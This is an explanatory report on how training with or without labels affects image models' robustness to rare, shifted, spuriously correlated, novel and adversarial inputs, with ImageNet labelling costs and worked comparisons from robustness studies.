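# Training with and without labels, and how each affects a model's handling of unusual inputs

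## Labels, unlabelled data and kinds of unusual input

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some examples carry a label, which is the answer given by a person or another trusted source, such as "cow" for a photograph or "tumour" for a tissue slide. Labelling takes money and expert time, while raw photographs, scans and text are often plentiful, so developers have to choose between a small labelled set, a large unlabelled one and a mixture of the two. The choice affects average accuracy and can also change how the model handles inputs that its training data barely covered, which may be the ones that matter most in medicine or driving.

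### Training with labels and without

In supervised training, the model produces an answer for each input, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between that answer and the label. Repeating this many times lowers the average error on the training set. Most of the image classifiers discussed below learned this way from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

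Unsupervised training uses inputs without labels. The oldest approach is reconstruction, in which an autoencoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and then rebuilds the input from that list. Given a photograph of a bird on a branch, the autoencoder achieves a low error only if the list holds enough information to redraw the bird, the branch and the sky behind them.

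Density estimation fits a model that gives every possible input a probability, and training raises the probability of the training examples. A model fitted to street scenes should give a high probability to an ordinary street and, ideally, a low one to a photograph of the sea bed.

In contrastive learning, the algorithm makes two altered copies of one photograph, perhaps cropped differently and with the colours changed. It trains the model to give both copies similar representations and to give other photographs different ones.

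The last approach hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by restoring missing words in sentences. The GPT models learned by predicting the next piece of a text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes this as self-supervised learning, the usual name for unsupervised training on a task made from the data itself.

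To turn a representation into an answer such as "cow" or "tumour", developers usually add a simple final layer, called a linear head, and train it on labelled examples. Training described as "without labels" therefore rarely avoids labels entirely.

Two methods combine labelled and unlabelled data. One is unsupervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning. For example, a hospital group might pretrain a model on a million unlabelled X-rays, then fine-tune it on two thousand that radiologists have labelled. The other is self-training, in which a model trained on the labelled examples assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled ones, and a new model learns from both sets.

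### Five ways for an input to be unusual

A rare class has very few examples in the training data. For instance, a wildlife classifier might be trained on thousands of photographs of deer but only eleven of a wild cat species.

In a shifted setting, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts like those that arise in real use. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model learns to find tumour tissue in slides from a few hospitals and must then find it in slides from another hospital, where staining and imaging differ.

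A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. An input is unusual when it breaks that link. A common example is a photo of a cow on a beach, given to a model trained almost entirely on cows standing on grass. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this by splitting an input x into core features xᶜ and spurious features xˢ. For a given label y, the core features have the same distribution in training and in use, P_train(xᶜ | y) = P_test(xᶜ | y), but the distribution of the spurious features changes. In the cow example, the animal's shape is a core feature, and the grass is a spurious one because the share of cows standing on it varies.

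An input can also belong to an unknown class, one that was absent from training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

Finally, someone may alter an input on purpose. An adversarial example is an image with small pixel changes computed to make a model fail. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) included several such attacks when they tested 204 ImageNet models for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One attack could change each pixel by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 76.1% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 21.2% on average under attack.

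A real input can be unusual in several of these ways at once. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a decent guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A scan from a new hospital therefore combined a shifted setting with a broken correlation. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found from more than 100,000 trained models that such combinations are usually, but not always, worse than either problem alone.

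### Answering and noticing

A slide from a new hospital has a correct answer, which a good model should give. A selfie sent to a food classifier fits none of its classes, so the only good response is to recognise this and decline to answer, or pass the image to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish these cases by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes are the same, and researchers mostly test whether the model still answers correctly. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, and researchers test whether the model detects them.

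The distinction is not always clear, since a factory inspection system has to notice a scratch on a product that still belongs to the usual class. But classifying unusual inputs correctly and detecting that they are unusual are separate abilities. A model may classify every slide from a new hospital correctly without detecting that the slides are different. A detector may flag all of them, including those the model would have classified correctly, and make the whole system useless at that hospital.

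*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, as summarised in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), reports a strong correlation between accuracy on known classes and success at detecting unknown ones, across network designs and training objectives. This is somewhat surprising, because a stronger classifier could instead have overfitted to the known classes.

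### Two opposed intuitions

Labels are useful because they carry information about which features matter. Training on thousands of photographs marked "cow" or "not cow" pushes a model towards whatever separates cows from everything else, and lets it ignore the weather and the make of the camera. Unlabelled photographs don't contain that information, however many there are.

Supervised training also lets a model rely on a single feature that predicts the label, even if it is not the feature people had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the labels, so a network could have used any of them. A simple fully connected network used location.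 It did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues do not expect larger datasets alone to fix this, because large datasets also have systematic biases.

The case for unlabelled training starts from this weakness. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call supervised objectives "target-driven" and unsupervised ones "input-driven". When two features predict the label equally well, supervised training doesn't push a model to learn both. An autoencoder has to keep both because it must reconstruct the whole image. If one feature later stops being useful, the other is still in the representation for a linear head to use. The same reasoning applies to detecting unusual inputs, since a model that kept only location has little information for detecting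 that an image is strange in some other respect.

However, unlabelled data doesn't indicate which parts of the input matter. An autoencoder that minimises pixel error is penalised more for a badly drawn sky than for a badly drawn beak, because the sky covers more pixels. If the representation has too little room for both, it may leave out the beak. Contrastive learning only partly avoids this problem, because the person who chooses the alterations decides what the model may ignore. For example, changing the colours trains the model to disregard colour, which is harmless for recognising cows but may cause errors in reading stained tissue. The linear head also still learns from labels, so it can reintroduce a shortcut.

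Both arguments are plausible, and neither settles how large the effects are. That takes measurement, and the choice of measure affects the result.

### The measures

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples from a different source, such as the unseen hospital. Both are averages, so either can be high even if the model does badly on one group of examples.

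Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples it classifies least accurately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. The two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. An ordinary supervised model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, although it classified every training image correctly, including those 56. The training labels contained counterexamples to the shortcut of judging a bird by its background, but the model fitted them without learning the general rule. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires extra labelling, because someone must record the background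 of each test image as well as the bird. *$A^2$* (2026) uses the measure for self-supervised image models, which are trained without labels, on Waterbirds and other datasets.

The usual measure of how well a detector notices unusual inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector scores each input for strangeness, and researchers plot the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as they vary the score needed to raise an alarm. The area under that curve equals the chance that a random unusual input scores above a random ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary photographs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unusual ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The unusual photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to score unusual inputs as less strange than ordinary ones.

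### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary inputs generally do better on shifted ones too, which makes OOD accuracy hard to interpret. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on shifted inputs against their accuracy on ordinary ones. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line once the axes were rescaled. Changing the model size, training length or number of training examples moved a model along the line but not off it.

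Taori and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the line. Let acc₁ be a model's in-distribution accuracy, acc₂ its OOD accuracy, and β(x) the OOD accuracy that standard models with in-distribution accuracy x typically reach. Effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

β comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of models that had neither extra data nor special robustness training, after converting those accuracies to the logit scale. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the log odds of a correct answer and the regression supplies w and b.

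Take an invented shift with w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which simply halves those odds. A standard model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. The shift cuts them to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Now compare two models whose accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the trend | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
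|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

B is slightly more accurate on the shifted inputs, but A is far more accurate on them than expected from its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The method that produced A is worth studying because a stronger model trained the same way might outperform both.

Real gains are smaller. NoisyStudent, an image model that used self-training and 300 million extra images, reached 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The trend predicted a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so the model's effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same extra images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so quantity alone does not explain the gain. Cutting the labelled ImageNet training set by factors of up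 to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More labels of the same kind should therefore improve accuracy on shifted inputs only about as much as the trend predicts.

A positive ρ does not always mean that a training method helps. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average ρ of +6.7 points on a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, yet their accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training, because they had lost more on ordinary inputs than they gained in ρ. Taori and colleagues call the difference in shifted accuracy with and without an intervention relative robustness, and say a useful method should have positive values of both measures.

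The measure also requires a trend to compare against, and sometimes there isn't one. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the unseen hospital.

Comparisons of effective robustness can also mislead when the models were trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their shifted test was CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only baseline, the ImageNet models showed 3.91 points of effective robustness. When the baseline included accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the figure fell to 0.56. Most of the apparent robustness came from measuring the ImageNet models' baseline accuracy only on CIFAR-10, which they had not been trained on.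 Comparisons between labelled and unlabelled training are especially prone to this error because the two often use different datasets.

Researchers still disagree about whether robustness to one kind of unusual input carries over to another. Jeon and colleagues report that a model which improves on one shift tends to improve on others. Taori and colleagues found almost no link between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and resistance to adversarial attacks (a correlation of −0.05), and only a weak one with resistance to noise, blur and similar corruptions (0.24). These results may differ partly because effective robustness subtracts out general accuracy, which helps on nearly every test. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports an earlier finding that training against adversarial examples can make a model worse under other shifts. A result on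 one of the five kinds of input is therefore weak evidence about the other four.

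## What it costs to label a large dataset

ImageNet is a well-documented case of what labels cost. Its builders wanted pictures for most English nouns and took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning in a hierarchy, with "whippet" under "dog".

### Building ImageNet

The first plan was to have undergraduates sort the pictures, but it was dropped because the work would have taken an estimated 19 years or so without a break. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides on the project's history, gives the calculation. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and three people would check every image. At two images per second, that came to 600 million seconds.

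The ImageNet team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. According to History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers*, the collection grew from zero images in July 2008 to three million that December and more than 11 million in April 2010.

For *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) collected pictures by querying several search engines with each category's synonyms. They also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about 10% of image search results at the time showed the right thing, so most of the labelling work was discarding pictures.

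Workers read a definition of one category and marked which of the candidate images contained it. Because workers make mistakes and disagree, the team collected several votes per image. At least ten workers voted on a first sample of each category, and the team used their votes to estimate how far to trust a given pattern of votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence passed a set threshold, so fine distinctions took more votes than coarse ones.

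Most research uses a subset of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images. Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% were correct.

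### How many labels are wrong

Later checks found far more errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained classifier to find doubtful labels in the validation set. Their method compares the classifier's predicted probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often images of one class are labelled as another. It then flags the images for which another class's predicted probability most exceeds that of the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each of the 5,440 flagged images. For 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label.

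This count missed any error that the classifier hadn't flagged, so experts then reviewed a sample of 1,934 flagged and unflagged images. They found a problem with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of the unflagged images with problems showed both the labelled class and another class, so the estimate depends heavily on whether such cases count as errors.

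Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, count these cases separately. They recruited and trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every object in the validation set that a person would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. These counts are not exact. An earlier relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 15.7%, and Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the two sets of annotations agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

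The gap between 0.3% and 12% probably comes partly from the question workers answered. Someone who sees a desert snake next to a definition of the Saharan horned viper has little reason to reject it. One image with that label actually shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which a crowd worker can't do in a few seconds.

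Wrong labels can also shape what a supervised model learns. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. One explanation is that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. The ranking may exaggerate the effect, though, because the proposed corrections came from a ResNet-50, and ResNet-18, a close relative, may simply tend to predict the same labels. On the full validation set, removing the errors hardly changed the order of the models.

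All of these checks concern validation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that a model's predictions matched about 90% of the labels in the much larger training set. A match doesn't prove that a label is correct, since the model may have learned the same mistake from other images.

### Time and price per label

Checking a proposed label is quick. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers averaged 5 seconds per image and experts averaged 67. Outlining an object takes longer. For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues collected outlines of 2.5 million objects in 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Workers spent about 20,000 hours noting which kinds of object each photograph contained and another 10,000 marking every instance. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for outlining, which took more than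 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 80 seconds each. At that rate, the outlines took about 55,000 hours, bringing the total to about 85,000 before anyone checked the results.

Driving datasets often need a class label for every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that finely labelling 5,000 street scenes took more than 1.5 hours per image, including quality control. Annotators labelled another 20,000 images with rough boundaries in less than 7 minutes each. In *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators saved time by labelling each stretch of street once, as a three-dimensional scene, instead of frame by frame. Each stretch took about three hours and covered about 240 frames, which is about 45 seconds per frame.

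Wages vary widely too. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite public estimates from 2023 that put pay for data annotation between about $1 and $50 an hour. Multiplying the two gives a rough labour cost per label:

| Label | Time | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker's check of an ImageNet label | 5 seconds | $0.001 | $0.07 |
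| Expert's check of an ImageNet label | 67 seconds | $0.02 | $0.93 |
| Outline of one object in COCO | 80 seconds | $0.02 | $1.10 |
| Coarse labelling of a street scene | 7 minutes | $0.12 | $5.83 |
| Fine labelling of a street scene | 1.5 hours | $1.50 | $75.00 |

The actual cost is higher, because the developer also pays for training and managing labellers, for rejected work, and usually for more than one label per image. The right-hand column is more realistic for medicine, where the labeller may have to be a specialist.

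Developers of language models also pay for other kinds of label. Specialists write good answers to difficult questions, and people make preference judgements by reading two answers from a model and marking the better one. Both tasks take longer than five seconds. If a judgement takes ten minutes, the same wage range gives a cost of 17 cents to $8.33, and an expert who can spot a subtle error in a proof may well charge more than $50 an hour. Much of the work is at the low end of the pay scale, and The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) describes data labelling as often low-paid, repetitive and precarious.

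### Text that developers didn't pay for

Language models pretrain on text that needs no labels, and developers have mostly taken it from the web for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of commissioning the same amount of writing from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with practically no time for thought, research or editing, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per 1,000 words, or about $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

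They applied these rates to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with what training had cost in hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. At these rates, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model. Their main range is 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. They deliberately used low assumptions, which put the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

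This is a replacement cost, not a price anyone would pay. A developer facing such a bill would buy less text and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel argue that writers deserve compensation, but they also present the opposing view that an engineer who learns something useful from a blog post doesn't owe its author a share of the next pay rise. The estimate helps explain why unlabelled data looks so cheap. Other people had already produced the text for their own reasons. When nobody has already produced the data, as with scans of a very rare disease, it can be expensive even before labelling starts.

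### Models as labellers

A model can do part of the labelling. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes the largest example here, SA-1B, a set of 1.1 billion object outlines on 11 million images. In the first stage, people drew outlines with a model's help, and the developers retrained the model as new outlines came in. The average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the second stage, the model outlined some objects by itself and people outlined others, to make the collection more varied. Their average time rose back to 34 seconds because these objects were harder. In the third stage, the model outlined everything in all 11 million images without human input. At 14 seconds each, people would have needed about 4.3 million hours to draw as many outlines.

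The time saved depends on the model and the task. *SAM 2* (2024), which introduces a successor model for video, reports that annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame with the original model's help and 4.5 seconds with the new model's. In a comparison for the next version, *SAM 3* (2025), annotators who started from the model's proposals took 40% longer than those who didn't, but found 9% more objects.

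The quality of machine-made labels is a separate problem. ImageNet's builders also considered relying on algorithms, but noted in their slides that a dataset made by a machine can only be as good as the best algorithms of its day. That objection was stronger in 2008 than it is now. In a test on difficult images, Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators reconsider cases where they disagreed with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of these cases and rejected it in the rest. Combining the model's labels with the annotators' therefore worked better than using either alone, though Volkov and colleagues warn that a model's suggestions may also sway the people checking them.

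### Why rare cases run out first

Suppose one image in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and a developer wants 100 labelled examples of that kind. Finding them by labelling images at random would take a million images on average. If five workers each spend 5 seconds checking every image, the job takes about 6,900 hours and costs between $7,000 and $350,000 at the wages above. Experts who take 67 seconds per image and charge $50 an hour would cost about $930,000, or $9,300 for each rare example. Fine labelling of a million street scenes would cost between $1.5 million and $75 million.

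A small budget may produce no examples at all. If each input has a probability p of being the rare case, the probability that n random inputs contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a case occurs once in every 10,000 examples, a developer who labels 5,000 examples chosen at random has about a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of having no instance of it in either the training set or the test set. The developer would need about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one.

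Labelling errors make things worse. Suppose workers wrongly marked one ordinary image in 1,000 as the rare case, which would be an excellent error rate by ImageNet's standards. A million images would then yield about 1,000 false examples alongside the 100 real ones, so roughly nine in ten of the "rare" labels would be wrong. An expert could recheck all 1,100 in about 20 hours, but the developer would have to know that the recheck was necessary.

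Dataset builders have often dealt with scarcity by leaving rare things out. Lin and colleagues removed categories if more than 5,000 examples would have been hard to find. Russakovsky and colleagues filtered out obscure classes when they first chose their 1,000 classes, and the smallest class in the final training set still has 732 images. In the original collection, about 20% of the categories had very few images. Deng and colleagues attributed this partly to categories that are hard to illustrate with pictures, such as "two-year-old horse", and partly to the web, which had few photographs of some animals, such as vespertilian bats.

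A dataset of scenes collected without balancing the classes has a long tail of rare classes. Lin and colleagues report that SUN, a collection of labelled scenes, contains 20,213 walls and 7,971 chairs but only 179 aeroplanes. A model trained on such data gets few examples of the rare classes, while a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no truly rare ones to learn.

### Choosing what to label

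Searching for images by keyword can leave fewer to check than choosing them at random. About one in ten results from ImageNet's search queries was correct, and at that rate, finding 100 good examples takes about 1,000 checks. Searching works best for things that have a name and that people photograph and caption. It also favours typical views. Lin and colleagues noticed that a search for "dog" mostly returns large dogs in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to get more cluttered scenes.

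Developers can search unlabelled recordings in a similar way. A company that records driving has far more video than it could label. Engineers who want examples of a horse-drawn cart might take one known frame, compute its representation and retrieve the frames with the closest representations. They could also use the car's own signals, such as sudden braking, to find moments to review. If one retrieved frame in ten shows a cart, getting 100 finely labelled carts takes 1,500 hours instead of 1.5 million. However, the engineers need an example or a description to start from, and the search may miss carts that look very different from the example.

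In active learning, the model itself helps to choose. Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, include such strategies in their survey of ways to reduce labelling effort. Developers train a model on a small labelled set, run it on the unlabelled images and send the ones it is least sure about to human labellers. They add the new labels, retrain and repeat. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

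H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. If a wildlife classifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to deer, fox and badger, H is 0.94, and the image goes to a labeller. If it gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.11, and the image stays in the pile.

Active learning, in which people label the images the model is least certain about, saves labels on images near the boundary between known classes, but it can miss unusual inputs. A classifier that has never seen a certain wild cat may call it a fox with 98% probability, so no person will look at the image. Active learning therefore relies on the model to notice unusual inputs, which it may be unable to do because nobody has labelled such inputs for it. Adding some randomly chosen images to each round is a sensible precaution, but 1,000 of them have less than a 10% chance of including a case that occurs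 once in 10,000.

Northcutt and colleagues used a classifier to find existing ImageNet labels that might be wrong, not to choose new images for labeling. They sent only the flagged images to workers, which avoided 89% of the checking. A flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but the error rates from their expert review imply that about three quarters of all the errors were among the unflagged images.

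Developers who already have labels sometimes look for difficult cases by collecting the images that models get wrong. But a correct answer also counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so the collection picks up mislabelled images too. Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them failed. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole set. These figures imply that a wrongly labelled image was roughly 12 times as likely to end up in the collection as a correctly labelled one. Only 11% were useful hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present.

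Several tests of how models handle unusual images began with this kind of selection. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong model misclassified even when given 324 crops of each. For 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct, according to the relabelling. ImageNet-A also started from a classifier's failures, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, a rate no higher than ImageNet's.

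## A controlled comparison when a misleading cue stops working

A model trained on data with a shortcut will probably use the shortcut, but it matters whether the model also kept the features that people wanted it to use. Shi and colleagues, who drew the contrast between target-driven and input-driven training, tested this with eight training algorithms and six image datasets. In most of the datasets, a misleading cue is correlated with the label in the training images but not in the test images.

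### Two heads on one frozen representation

Of the eight algorithms, one was ordinary supervised training, three were self-supervised, and four were autoencoders. Of the self-supervised algorithms, SimCLR is a standard contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image and pushes different images apart. SimSiam and BYOL match copies without pushing different images apart, so they use other devices to stop the network from giving every image the same representation. One autoencoder was plain and the other three were variational, which means they encode an image as a range of likely values instead of a single list of numbers.

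Each algorithm trained a network f on in-distribution images. Shi and colleagues then froze f, which fixed its representation of each image, and trained two linear heads on top of it. They trained the ordinary head, cᵢ, on labelled in-distribution images and the retrained head, cₒ, on a small set of labelled OOD images. Below, accᵢ(f, c) and accₒ(f, c) are the accuracies of network f with head c on in-distribution and OOD test images.

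Linear head bias is the gain in OOD accuracy when the retrained head replaces the ordinary one:

b = accₒ(f, cₒ) − accₒ(f, cᵢ).

Shift sensitivity is the drop in accuracy that remains even with the retrained head:

s = accᵢ(f, cᵢ) − accₒ(f, cₒ).

A large b means the representation held useful information that the ordinary head didn't use. A large s suggests that the information is missing or is in a form that a linear head can't use. The sum b + s equals accᵢ(f, cᵢ) − accₒ(f, cᵢ), which is the drop in accuracy a user would see after deploying the model with its ordinary head. Shi and colleagues call this sum "effective robustness", but Taori and colleagues use that name for a different measure, which compares a model with the trend among standard models.

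### When the cue is perfect

Each image in MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with an aeroplane, so either half predicts the label. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images pair digits and photographs at random, and the model has to name the vehicle.

CdSprites works the same way with coloured shapes. In the training images, every oval might be purple, every heart cyan and every square white. The OOD images pair colours with shapes at random, and the model has to name the shape.

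The table gives average accuracies for each kind of training. Shi and colleagues report the last column directly, and adding s to it or subtracting b from it gives the other two.

| Dataset | Training | In-distribution, ordinary head | OOD, ordinary head | OOD, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR (vehicle) | Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| | Autoencoder | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
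| | Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| CdSprites (shape) | Self-supervised | 100% | 33.4% | 82.7% |
| | Autoencoder | 100% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| | Supervised | 100% | 33.3% | 44.0% |

With their ordinary heads, all three kinds of model fell to chance, which is 50% for two vehicles and 33.3% for three shapes, so those results alone give no reason to prefer one kind of training. On MNIST-CIFAR, retraining the head added 34.8 points for the self-supervised models and 29.3 for the autoencoders, but only 0.8 for the supervised ones. The models trained without labels had kept information about the vehicle in their representations, while the supervised models had almost none for a retrained head to recover. The head needed labels from the shifted data to use this information.

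The ordinary head fails because the digit is the easier feature to use. Suppose a representation contains one value that always identifies the digit and another that identifies the vehicle correctly 86% of the time. On the training images, a head that relies on the digit makes no mistakes, so training gives the digit most of the weight. Once digits and vehicles are paired at random, the same head is right half the time.

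It is a little unfair to call the supervised network's answer wrong, because nothing in its training images indicated that the label meant the vehicle and not the digit. When Shi and colleagues tested it on the digit in the OOD images, it scored 97.7% with a retrained head. A cue that nearly always works is a more realistic concern. On CdSprites, Shi and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and shape to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Supervised and self-supervised networks then classified shape perfectly with retrained heads. The autoencoders stayed at around 50% whatever the correlation, so the colour cue does not explain their poor accuracy on shape. They probably did not represent shape in a form that a linear head could use.

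### Tumour slides and satellite images

Shi and colleagues also used two real datasets from WILDS. An extended version of WILDS adds unlabelled images to both. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, comes from slides of lymph nodes to which breast cancer may have spread. The original collection has 1,000 slides from five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues used patches from the only 50 with tumour annotations. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, 34,904 validation patches from a fourth and 85,054 test patches from a fifth.

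FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, such as shopping malls and airports, from five regions of the world. According to *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023), the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The two sets therefore differ mainly in time, but models are usually scored on their accuracy in the region where they do worst, so differences between regions matter too.

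For the retrained heads, Shi and colleagues set aside 10% of the OOD test images, or about 8,500 tissue patches and 2,200 satellite images.

| Dataset | Training | In-distribution, ordinary head | OOD, ordinary head | OOD, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (average accuracy) | Self-supervised | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| | Autoencoder | 86.7% | 55.2% | 86.9% |
| | Supervised | 90.3% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
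| FMoW (worst region) | Self-supervised | 38.7% | 22.3% | 29.6% |
| | Autoencoder | 27.8% | 15.5% | 22.8% |
| | Supervised | 73.3% | 28.7% | 35.6% |

On Camelyon17, self-supervised training led supervised training by 3 points with the retrained head. This lead is small, since results vary by about 2 points between runs. Two of the three self-supervised algorithms, SimCLR (92.7%) and SimSiam (86.7%), differed by 6 points, so the choice between them mattered more than whether the network had trained on labels.

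On this dataset, autoencoders rank far behind supervised training when the models use ordinary heads, but tie with it when the heads are retrained. The three variational autoencoders did no better than guessing at the new hospital with ordinary heads (49% to 51%), but scored 87% to 88% with retrained ones.

On FMoW, the supervised network was the most accurate with either head, but it also had by far the largest drop, with a shift sensitivity of 37.7 points, against 9.1 for the self-supervised models and 5.0 for the autoencoders. Much of this difference comes from the models' starting accuracy. The supervised network fell from 73.3% to 35.6%, while the self-supervised models started at only 38.7%. A model that guessed at random among the 62 classes would have a shift sensitivity of zero, but it would be right only about 1.6% of the time.

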